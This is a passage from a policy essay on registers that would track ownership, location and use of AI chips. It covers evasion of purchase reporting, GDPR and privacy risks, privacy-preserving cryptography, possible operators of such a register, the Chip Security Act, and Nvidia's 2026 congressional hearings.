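| Every separate GPU | Tens of millions of buyers a year | Private resales and cards already sold |
| The fastest models | Anyone buying one | Large numbers of slightly slower cards |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners of about 38 or more RTX 5090s | Owners who stay silent, and small clusters joined over the internet |
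| Purchases of more than eight cards | Shops and wholesalers | Used cards and split purchases |
| No consumer hardware | Nobody | Any stockpile, until inspectors or intelligence agencies find it |

Bulk purchases are the best place to start. The reports would come from businesses that already keep sales records, and a gamer with one card would never appear in them. However, buyers could avoid being reported by splitting their purchases between shops, which is known as structuring. Somebody who bought seven RTX 5090s from each of six shops would have 42 cards, the equivalent of almost 18 H100s, without any shop filing a report. As with the early warnings for cloud customers, the reporting limit for each shop would need to be lower than the limit for the buyer's total.

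Regulators could also pick a random sample of consumer GPUs and ask distributors to show that ordinary customers bought them, as the flexHEG study suggests. If one organisation had secretly acquired a million of the 47 million cards sold in a year, about 110 checks would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of its cards. Distributors could still produce false receipts, so investigators would have to contact some of the named buyers. This would intrude on about a hundred people a year, whereas a full register would need the names of tens of millions.

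## What would the records reveal about people, and could they be kept private?

The first entry in a gamer's compute passport would contain details that Micro Center collects on its form for RTX 5090 buyers. It would give the buyer's name and address, which show where a graphics card worth $6,000 or more probably is, and later entries would reveal more.

A location check shows where the device is. A desktop PC rarely moves, but if a gaming laptop replies from Portugal for two weeks in August, its owner is probably on holiday. Delay checks are too imprecise to show which hotel the owner is staying in.

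Usage logs reveal the most about someone's daily life. Hourly readings of how busy a GPU is would show when its owner gets home and goes to bed. Power readings like those that Gargiulo and Kulp took from an H200 might also show whether someone was running a language model. Some people run one at home so that no company can see their questions. The log would still show when they were using the model, though not what they asked.

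For companies, the main worry is trade secrets. A rival with access to usage logs could see when a training run ended and guess when the new model would come out. The rival could also work out the model's size, which many developers keep secret. If the logs showed a total of 2.85 × 10^24 operations and the developer had said that it used 9.5 trillion tokens, the rival could apply the rule of six operations per parameter per token and get 50 billion parameters.

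Cloud companies already hold much of this information, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests they keep only high-level records for oversight. It also warns that oversight could affect American cloud companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

Leaving out names doesn't always keep people anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Similarly, thousands of people own an RTX 5090, but perhaps only one of them lives in a particular village. Published totals can also reveal what someone owns. If a district's computing capacity rises by 12 H100-equivalents in the month that a new company moves in, competitors can guess that the added capacity belongs to that company.

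### When is a serial number personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable individuals. A serial number identifies a chip, so whether the GDPR applies depends on who has the number and whether they can link it to an individual.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about vehicle identification numbers in *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023). It held that the number is personal data only for someone who can reasonably link it to a particular person. A registration certificate makes this possible because it shows both the number and the holder's name. The number generally isn't personal data for the manufacturer if the vehicle belongs to a company.

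By the same reasoning, the serial number of GPU X-000417 would usually fall outside the GDPR while a cloud company owned it. A gaming card's serial number would be personal data for a shop that knew who had bought the card. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a legal way to get the missing information counts as a means somebody is reasonably likely to use. So if a regulator had the power to ask shops for buyers' names, it couldn't avoid the GDPR by storing gaming cards' serial numbers without names.

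Company hardware can raise the same issue. The EDPB describes a taxi firm that collects location data to plan better routes but can also use it to see when its drivers take breaks. Similarly, if only one engineer uses a workstation, its usage log would reveal that engineer's working hours.

The GDPR doesn't forbid governments from requiring such records. In the vehicle case, the CJEU allowed manufacturers to share the numbers because a law required it for a defined purpose in the public interest, and because nobody had pointed to a less restrictive method that would work as well. A register of data-centre chips could probably meet this test. A register of every gaming card would be harder to justify, because inspectors could instead check a sample of sales, which would intrude on far fewer people.

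In 2014, the same court struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations for six months to two years, partly because the law covered people with no connection to serious crime. Opponents could raise the same objection to usage logs that recorded what every home GPU had done.

EU institutions are also negotiating the definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed that information shouldn't count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). In October, the member states' governments agreed to keep the existing definition and add an article on pseudonyms, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Paypers'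 *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports critics' concern that the addition would still narrow the law, so that user IDs and similar identifiers would regularly fall outside it. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. A regulator that could look up a card's buyer could identify the person, so its records would probably count as personal data under any of these versions.

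### Intel's processor serial number

Intel put a readable serial number into ordinary PCs in 1999. According to *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* (Brand, 1999), the company announced in January that every Pentium III processor would have one, and promoted it as a way to make online shopping and banking safer. Companies could also use the number to keep track of their computers.

Privacy groups objected to linkability, the ability to tell that two records belong to the same device or person. If two websites read the same number, they could combine what they knew about a visitor. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the feature to Social Security numbers, which Americans use as a general form of identification. Campaigners called for a boycott of Intel and parodied its logo with the words "Big Brother Inside".

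Some of the alarm was exaggerated. The ACLU's page repeats a press report that a computer would automatically send out its number whenever it was online. Intel's briefing for PC makers, *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High 2000), explains that a website could read the number only after sending software to the PC. Intel also supplied a program that turned the feature off, and changed the program's default setting to "off" after the protests.

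But the off switch had a weakness. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK)'s *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* points out that under Intel's recommended settings, any software that the owner had installed could read the number after the PC started and before Intel's program ran. Somebody who wrote under two pseudonyms on one PC might then be exposed, which could be dangerous in a country that persecutes its critics. The group didn't oppose serial numbers in principle. It mainly objected to Intel making the decision for PC owners without consulting them.

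In April 2000, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) quoted an anonymous Intel source who said the benefits weren't worth the damage to the company's reputation. Intel confirmed a week later that its next processor wouldn't have the feature. According to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), the company denied that privacy groups had forced the change, though a spokesman admitted "an element of negativity" around the numbers. A Microsoft spokesman said Microsoft had never used them and knew of no software company that had. Weak demand may therefore have mattered as much as the protests, which were fairly small. High counted a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day about a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994.

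Intel could calm some of its critics by letting owners switch off the serial numbers in its chips, but a compute passport that owners could switch off would be useless for oversight. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK) noted that the serial numbers could have helped to trace stolen chips, which is similar to what a compute passport would do, but that Intel didn't seem to be pursuing this use.

### Adding up requires linking

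Suppose that Ida, a freelance animator, owns three GPUs with ratings of 5, 4 and 3 units, and that anyone with 10 units or more has to register. (A real limit would be far higher.) Her total is 12, so she has to register. The regulator can work this out only by linking the three records, but linking records also lets it build up a picture of what Ida owns and does.

Cryptographers can hide the link with anonymous credentials, which let someone prove that they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. If each of Ida's GPUs proved only that it was genuine and gave its rating, the regulator would see a 5, a 4 and a 3 among thousands of other replies. It couldn't tell whether these belonged to one person or three, and each is below the limit of 10. The regulator could add up all the replies to get a national total, but it couldn't total each owner's GPUs to find who was over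 the limit.

Anonymous credentials alone would therefore defeat the purpose of a compute passport. Cryptography offers several compromises, which reveal some links but not others.

### Anonymous attestation

The TPMs that identify PCs faced a similar problem. When Intel dropped its serial number, it pointed to the work of an industry alliance on trusted computing, and the TPM came out of that work. In an early version, an outside authority certified each TPM's identity. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes the main disadvantage, which was that the authority knew which computer it was dealing with. A method called direct anonymous attestation avoids this. Applied to GPUs, it would work as follows:

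1. The GPU proves to its maker that it is genuine. The maker gives it a credential for a secret key that the maker never sees.
2. The regulator sends a challenge and a label, called a basename, such as "first quarter of 2027".
3. The GPU signs both and proves that it has a credential, without showing which one. The regulator can check the signatures of every GPU in the group with a single public key.
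4. The GPU also sends a pseudonym, which it calculates from its secret key and the basename.

The same key and basename always produce the same pseudonym, but a different basename produces one that nobody can match to the first. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses this property to limit how much data each anonymous contributor can submit. *Trollthrottle* (2020) applies it to online comments, where a repeated pseudonym shows that someone has used the same basename twice.

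To calculate the pseudonym, the GPU turns the basename into a number *b*, raises it to the power of its secret key *k*, and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*:

pseudonym = *b*^*k* mod *p*.

The table uses *p* = 23, with *b* = 2 in the first quarter and *b* = 3 in the second. A real system would use numbers so large that nobody could work out the key from the pseudonym.

| GPU's rating | Secret key | Pseudonym, first quarter | Pseudonym, second quarter |
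|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2^4 mod 23 = 16 | 3^4 mod 23 = 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 2^7 mod 23 = 13 | 3^7 mod 23 = 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2^9 mod 23 = 6 | 3^9 mod 23 = 18 |

The regulator won't count a GPU twice in one quarter, because the second reply would have the same pseudonym as the first. But it can't tell that the three GPUs have the same owner. To show that, the GPUs would have to calculate their pseudonyms from a key that belongs to Ida. If her key were 7, all three would send 13 in the first quarter, and the regulator would find that the owner with pseudonym 13 had 12 units. In the second quarter, her pseudonym would change to 2.

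This works only if Ida has a single key. If she got a second key in her brother's name and used it for her smallest GPU, the regulator would see one owner with 9 units and another with 3. An office would have to check people's identity documents before issuing keys, and keep its list of names away from the regulator. Changing her pseudonym may not protect her. If nobody else has GPUs rated 5, 4 and 3, the regulator can recognise her by that combination every quarter.

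### A private total with a proof

Ida could instead add up the ratings herself and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the total is below 10. This kind of proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

When Ida buys a GPU, the maker gives her its rating in a sealed form, signed so that she can't change it. The seal hides the rating *v* behind a random number *r* that only Ida and the maker know:

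*C* = *g*^*v* × *h*^*r*,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic again uses remainders. Multiplying sealed ratings adds up the numbers inside them:

*g*^5*h*^*r*₁ × *g*^4*h*^*r*₂ × *g*^3*h*^*r*₃ = *g*^12*h*^(*r*₁+*r*₂+*r*₃).

The regulator can do this multiplication without learning any of the ratings. Ida then has to prove that the sealed total is below 10, which she can't do because it is 12.

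If Ida leaves out the GPU rated 3, however, the total is 9 and her proof is still valid. The proof guarantees that she added correctly, but not that she included every GPU. To fix this, sellers could send the sealed rating of every GPU to a register under the buyer's key, and Ida would have to include every entry under her key. The regulator would then know how many GPUs were registered to her, though not how powerful they were. It would still miss any that she had bought second-hand for cash.

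The flexHEG receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose would work similarly, but each total would cover only the computing that went into one model. A company that trained several models could give a valid proof for each without revealing how much computing power it owned.

Trail of Bits describes two practical problems with zero-knowledge proofs based on travel passports. A passport can't produce the proof itself, so the holder has to trust an app or website with the passport's contents. Ida could avoid this by running the program on her own PC. People might also lend their proofs to others. A friend with one small GPU could give Ida his proof that he is below the limit, so the regulator would have to tie each proof to its owner's key and to a fresh challenge.

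### A joint sum between registries

Now suppose three registries, A, B and C, each have a record of one of Ida's GPUs. They want to know her total without showing one another their files. Each registry splits its figure into three random pieces, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. The pieces add up to the original figure if everyone keeps only the last two digits of each sum.

| | Rating | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
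|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry A | 5 | 62 | 17 | 26 |
| Registry B | 4 | 31 | 88 | 85 |
| Registry C | 3 | 9 | 44 | 50 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 12 | 02 | 49 | 61 |

A single piece reveals nothing, because it is a random number. Each registry adds up the pieces it has and announces the result. The three results, 2, 49 and 61, add up to 112, and the last two digits are Ida's total, 12.

If the total is announced, A and B can share their figures, subtract 5 and 4 from 12, and learn that C has 3. A longer calculation of the same kind can compare the hidden total with the limit, so that the registries learn only whether Ida has reached the limit.

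The registries also have to agree on who Ida is. They could match their records by tax number, but they would miss a GPU she registered in somebody else's name.

This method suits cloud companies, which already know their own customers but don't want to share customer lists with competitors. They could use it to catch the developer in the earlier example who bought 40% of the limit from each of three providers.

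### Naming owners only above the limit

The last compromise keeps Ida anonymous until her total reaches 10. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the limit is 2 instead of 10 and the number 17 stands for Ida's name. Her software picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line *y* = 17 + 4*x*. Her first unit of computing power reveals the point (1, 21). Lines through that point can cross the vertical axis anywhere, so the regulator learns nothing about her name. Her second unit reveals (2, 25). The regulator can now draw the line, which crosses the axis at 17.

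For a limit of 10, Ida's software uses a curve that takes ten points to determine. The GPUs rated 5 and 4 reveal a total of nine points, so she stays anonymous. The third GPU brings the total to 12, which is enough to reveal her name. The regulator also needs a pseudonym to tell which points belong to her, so it can see small owners' ratings but not their names. Ida could again avoid detection by using a second key for one of her GPUs.

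*Scrappy* (2023) describes a related technique, periodic *k*-times anonymous authentication, which lets someone authenticate anonymously up to *k* times in each period. In some versions, anyone who exceeds *k* loses their anonymity.

Apple designed a system on this principle in 2021 to find images of child abuse that people uploaded to its cloud storage. Its staff would have been able to see an account's matching images only after about 30 matches. Critics warned that governments could make Apple search for other kinds of material, and the company dropped the plan in 2022.

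Nobody seems to have used any of these methods to add up chips, but most of the underlying cryptography is in use elsewhere.

| Method | What the regulator learns about Ida | Whom people would have to trust | Largest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous attestation with an owner's key | Somebody has GPUs rated 5, 4 and 3 | Chip makers and the office that issues keys | Intel had shipped over 2.4 billion keys for its version by 2016, each for a single device |
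| Private total with a proof | She can't prove that she is below 10 | Chip makers and whoever records sales | Monero, a cryptocurrency, has hidden payment amounts this way for years |
| Joint sum | She has reached 10 | The registries, not to conspire or enter false figures | Estonian researchers linked about 10 million tax records with education records in 2015 |
| Names only above the limit | Her name, because she has reached 10 | Chip makers, the office that issues keys and whoever updates the software | None known for computing power |

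None of the four would find a GPU missing from the records, and an owner with a false identity could evade all of them. Registering people's identities reliably would help the regulator but would also create the list of names that privacy campaigners worry about.

This is less of a problem for companies, whose names and owners are often in public registers. A company's rivals shouldn't see its records, but the regulator can usually know who it is. If a register leaves out small holders, joint sums between cloud companies are probably the most useful of these methods. Keys that hide an owner's identity would matter much more if governments tried to include people like Ida.

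### How governments and criminals could misuse the records

A register can gain new uses after people have accepted the original one. In 2020, Singapore's government told the public that data from its contact-tracing app would be used only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021, it disclosed that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations. Parliament soon limited this to serious crimes, but by then most residents were using the app or an equivalent token.

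A register of GPUs would be useful for many other purposes. Tax officials could use it to look for undeclared cryptocurrency income, and the police could use it to look for people who make fake videos. Such uses might well be popular, and each could seem like a small addition to an existing system.

The government could also add new rules remotely if the hardware allowed it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG device could disable its chip unless it installed an update about every three months. This would let engineers fix security flaws quickly, but owners couldn't refuse an update that made the device report more about them. They could find out about the change, though, because the design would be public. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

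Leaks are a more ordinary danger. In 2020, hackers published the names, home addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, which sells devices for storing cryptocurrency. Some then received threats from people who assumed they were rich. A list of homes with RTX 5090s would similarly interest burglars. A foreign intelligence agency would be more interested in a list of data centres and the number of chips in each.

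The hardest misuse to prevent is surveillance by the government that runs the register. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that hardware monitoring could let authorities unreasonably watch individuals who use their chips for legitimate purposes. For example, a government that persecuted journalists might look for people who run language models at home instead of using a service it can monitor. Legal safeguards may not help much. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK) observed in 1999 that police and intelligence agencies are often exempt from them, and the EDPB notes that a foreign agency may not be bound by the laws that restrict a domestic one.

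Anonymous attestation protects privacy only partly, because a court could order the office that issues keys to hand over its list. Travel passports have a similar weakness. According to Trail of Bits, passport chips give random identifiers to stop strangers from tracking them, but anyone who has scanned the passport, such as a border officer or a hotel, can get around this. Similarly, an inspector who had read a GPU's serial number and seen whose house it was in could link it to that person without breaking the cryptography.

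### Collecting less

Some of these dangers would shrink if the regulator kept less information. It needs only each customer's monthly totals to apply a yearly limit on computing done, not the 8,760 hourly readings that a single GPU produces in a year. The cloud company could delete the hourly readings once the period for checking the total had passed. Ownership records would have to last longer, because investigators use them to trace smuggled chips through several sales. People's names could still be removed from those records a few years after a chip was confirmed destroyed.

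Deleting records protects people from a later government that might use them for new purposes, but it doesn't remove copies that have already leaked. It also means that a regulator that deleted its detailed logs after three months couldn't go back to them if it found evidence of a secret training run a year later.

Location records can be coarse for most purposes. An export official who wants to know whether a chip is in China needs only a yes or no, so the server could delete the timings after working out the answer. To add up computing power by site, the regulator could ask only the owners of large clusters which building their chips are in.

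Owners could also offer proof voluntarily. Under the flexHEG proposal, they could use the guarantee processor to back up their own claims, for example if accused of exceeding a limit. This option is worth having, but it can't replace compulsory records, because an owner with something to hide wouldn't take part. It also might not stay voluntary in practice. If 95% of owners offered proof, inspectors would naturally focus on the other 5%, including those who had refused only to protect their privacy.

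## Who would run the system, and how close is it to existing?

Owners with something to hide won't volunteer their records, so whoever runs the system needs the power to demand them. The candidates are chip design companies, national agencies, and an international body modelled on nuclear inspection.

### Chipmakers

Nvidia could create a passport for each new GPU almost at once. It knows the serial number, the rated performance and the first buyer, and it already certifies the keys that identify its newest data-centre GPUs. It knows much less about what happens to a GPU after the first sale. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang blamed a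 supply chain too complicated to track and said the chips had leaked from "our customers' customers' customer".

A chipmaker that ran the register would get detailed information about its customers. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's GPUs but also design competing chips, so they would be reluctant to tell Nvidia where every GPU was and how heavily it was used. Nvidia could also make future deliveries depend on a customer's answers. Its register would leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips, so someone else would still have to combine the different makers' figures.

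Chipmakers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from a sale even if a smuggler later gets the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Congressman Bill Foster describes a data centre in Singapore that passed an inspection by Nvidia and was empty within a couple of weeks. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether chip companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight".

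### National agencies

A national agency can punish people who lie to it. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already receives export licence applications and, since November, monthly reports on some shipments. It knows much less about chips that never leave the country. A European agency could require data centres in the EU to register their GPUs, but it couldn't send inspectors to the data centre in New Carlisle, even if Europeans were using a model trained there.

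An agency with a full register would know where its country's computing power is. It could use this information to enforce a limit on AI training, but also to decide which companies to investigate for other reasons. Foreign governments would have the most to fear if the US kept the register for the whole world. Foster thinks other democracies wouldn't accept an American president deciding alone which GPUs may keep running. He also reports a startling level of mistrust of the US government among scientists who have worked in Europe and Asia.

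American politicians don't fully trust the agency's leadership either. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It keeps accounts of the material that countries declare, and verifies them with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari describes a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency similar to the IAEA, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

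No such agency exists, so it would start with no data of its own. It would have to rely on declarations from governments and chipmakers, which its inspectors could compare with one another and with what they found on site. These checks can miss whatever a government doesn't declare. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. Governments learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, and agreed on wider inspection powers in 1997. Similarly, an inspector could find all 10,000 GPUs on one site's list and learn nothing about a site that isn't on any list. A government can also expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002.

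The agency's main new power would be access to the world's most valuable data centres. Developers would worry about their trade secrets, and the US and China would each suspect the other of using inspectors as spies.

Governments wouldn't have to trust a single country with the system's keys, though. Foster suggests splitting the key that signs chips' operating licences among six countries, so that any four could sign. As in the method for naming owners only above a limit, each country would hold one point on a curve, and it would take four points to determine the curve. The system could keep running if two countries dropped out, which would help if a war took Taiwan out of it. Any three countries could block a licence by refusing to sign. Small members would still need some trust in the rest, because any four countries could cut off the other two.

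Governments could sign passport records the same way, with less at stake than when they license chips to run. But Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype and designers still have to decide what happens when one party doesn't respond.

Foster also suggests a way inspectors could monitor a data centre between visits. They would connect a device they trust, perhaps a locked-down iPhone, to its internal network. The device would send each GPU a challenge, and a signed reply within 10 microseconds would show that the GPU was no more than about a mile away. That is precise enough to count the chips at one site, which a reference server in another city can't do. At 10 microseconds each, checking 100,000 GPUs would take one second. However, the 10 microseconds include the time a GPU takes to calculate its signature, so it would have to sign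 very quickly.

The three candidates could share the work. Chipmakers could open the records, national agencies could keep them and punish false entries, and an international body could check the agencies' totals if governments ever agreed to create one. The US government and Nvidia have started on parts of the first two jobs, but their aim is to stop smuggling.

### The bills in Congress

Four Republicans and four Democrats, including Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the purpose was to give confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

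In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be a delay check, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from an American or other reliable company that it controls the chips and can account for all of them. The department could also accept other methods. If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, the deadlines would be:

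| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Recommend mechanisms to Congress |
| September 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| December 2027 | Issue final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| December 2028 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| December 2030 | Decide whether to require them |

The blogger Laiba Rehman says in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this is far too slow, and notes that the original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement instead of a year. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprises, so an owner could prepare for them.

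The bill had become weaker in another way by June. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required the final rules to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was still outside restricted countries, but in the June version the rules "may" include it. The department could also waive the requirements altogether if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

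The bill now looks likely to become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing, Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package, and that negotiators had changed it very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one by 5 December.

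The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay informants. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as still waiting for the House to act. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* explains that people whose original information led to a fine would get 10% to 30% of the money. A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. Rewarding informants could complement a register, because an employee who helped to set up replica servers would know about a fraud that the records didn't show.

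### Nvidia's announcement and the hearings

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress that week, Nvidia announced stricter controls of its own. It will require specialist AI cloud companies (neoclouds) outside the US to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to provide records for BIS audits of which GPUs they have and where. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the requirement as covering non-US neoclouds in general, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to some of them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery and has created the post of chief compliance officer.

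This was a marked change, as Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A company can introduce a condition of sale much faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can drop the condition just as fast. This condition doesn't cover cloud companies in the US or chips from other makers.

The announcement didn't satisfy Congress. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee saw "willful blindness" in the testimony, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. Nvidia's general counsel contradicted Huang the next day. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, senators discussed subpoenaing Nvidia's board members.

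Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips and employed an executive with whom Huang had an undisclosed relationship. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible smuggling, and that the Commerce Department has barred it from buying advanced technology without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang denied giving the executive confidential information. He told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating.

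Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to Huang's testimony. Ending sales penalized Megaspeed but didn't help Nvidia locate the GPUs it had already sold. An agency with legal powers and a list of serial numbers would have had a better chance of finding them.

### Tracking chips without adding them up

None of these measures would tell a regulator who was gathering enough computing power to build the most capable AI systems.

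| Measure | Question it would help to answer | Adds up a company's computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Has an exported chip reached a restricted country? | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Does anybody know of an illegal export? | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Does an overseas cloud company still have its GPUs where it should? | No |

Suppose a company installs 200,000 GPUs in Malaysia with the necessary licences and another 200,000 in Texas, then trains one model on all of them. The GPUs in Malaysia pass every check because they are where they should be, and those in Texas aren't checked. The measures work as intended, but officials don't learn from them that a training run far above the EU's threshold has taken place. The Standard describes three other chip bills before Congress, which also concern what China can buy, rent or make. The November rule on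 remote access does add up computing power, but only to limit what companies from certain countries can use.

The Chip Security Act's optional record of each exported chip's location and end-user is the beginnings of a compute passport. If the Commerce Department kept that record and added each chip's rated performance, it could easily calculate a total for every foreign end-user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help governments check compliance with an AI treaty.

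### The case against tracking

In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia argued that a hacker could find and use any such feature a government had put in the chips. If millions of GPUs had the same feature, one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once.

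A register of American chips also needs foreign customers to accept it. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia's representatives in mid-2025 to discuss US location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. They had some reason to ask, since a senior US official said the following week that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips. Buyers in other countries might share these suspicions, and any chips they bought from China's Huawei instead wouldn't appear on an American register.

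Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, doubts that officials would learn much from a chip's location. A GPU in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer warns that the tracking system would create a record of sensitive sites, which attackers could target. Honest companies would bear the costs, while smugglers could disable the location signals or route them through other computers. Rerouting works less well against delay checks, because the detour slows the reply.

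Opponents also have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to control, because Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes that it will. He would like chips to stop working unless their operators renewed a licence, perhaps every six months, and describes negotiations over the conditions for those licences as the "endgame". The original bill, however, only asked for a study of such mechanisms.

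Some opposition is already written into state law. In April 2025, Montana passed the first US "right to compute" law, and legislators elsewhere have proposed similar ones. The law allows Montana's government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. It couldn't stop a federal register, because federal law takes priority. It could obstruct a register run by Montana, although a court might decide that recording who owns a GPU doesn't restrict anyone's use of it. A register that included home computers would probably face much more opposition of this kind than one limited to data centres.

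### The supporters' reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers most of these objections by pointing to delay checks. A chip's owner could install them as a software update and see what the software did. The checks would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, but couldn't reveal what it was being used for or switch it off. Data-centre operators already collect more revealing information, such as each GPU's power use. Sites without an internet connection could choose audits instead.

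The fund cites working prototypes on H100s and Nvidia's statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law requires it, but nobody can provide that proof without deploying the technology widely. The fund also argues that tracking could increase exports, because officials who can check where chips are have less reason to block sales to whole regions.

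This argument is convincing for delay checks, because a program that returns a signed number is very different from a backdoor. But the fund overstates the bill's limits when it claims that kill switches are forbidden. The June text says only that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require them, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. The fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the optional government record of every exported chip.

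Some of the reassurances wouldn't apply to a compute passport. The fund says the bill checks "where chips are, not what they compute", but a passport could record how much they compute, and a regulator couldn't add up a total if every company kept its records to itself. The fund also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read private messages, partly because delay checks need no new hardware. A flexHEG guarantee processor would be new hardware, so the comparison would be stronger, although the processor's design would be public, unlike the Clipper Chip's.

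Hoefer's preferred alternatives are closer to a compute passport than location tracking is. They include monitoring who acquires high-end chips and how they use them, vetting customers better, and supervising resellers. Someone who agreed with Hoefer about location tracking could still support recording who holds and uses each chip.

### How ready are the parts?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. These are the ones most relevant to a compute passport:

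| Parts of the system | Ansari's rating | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records, physical inspections, analysis of trade data | Currently deployable | Prototypes or working systems exist |
| Chip registry, checks on cloud customers' identities, delay-based location checks | Near-term | Engineers have work to do, but no basic research |
| Meters on chips, proof of what a training run did | Requires research and development | The idea is plausible but has no working prototype |
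| Shared control of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Nobody has a clear way to build it |

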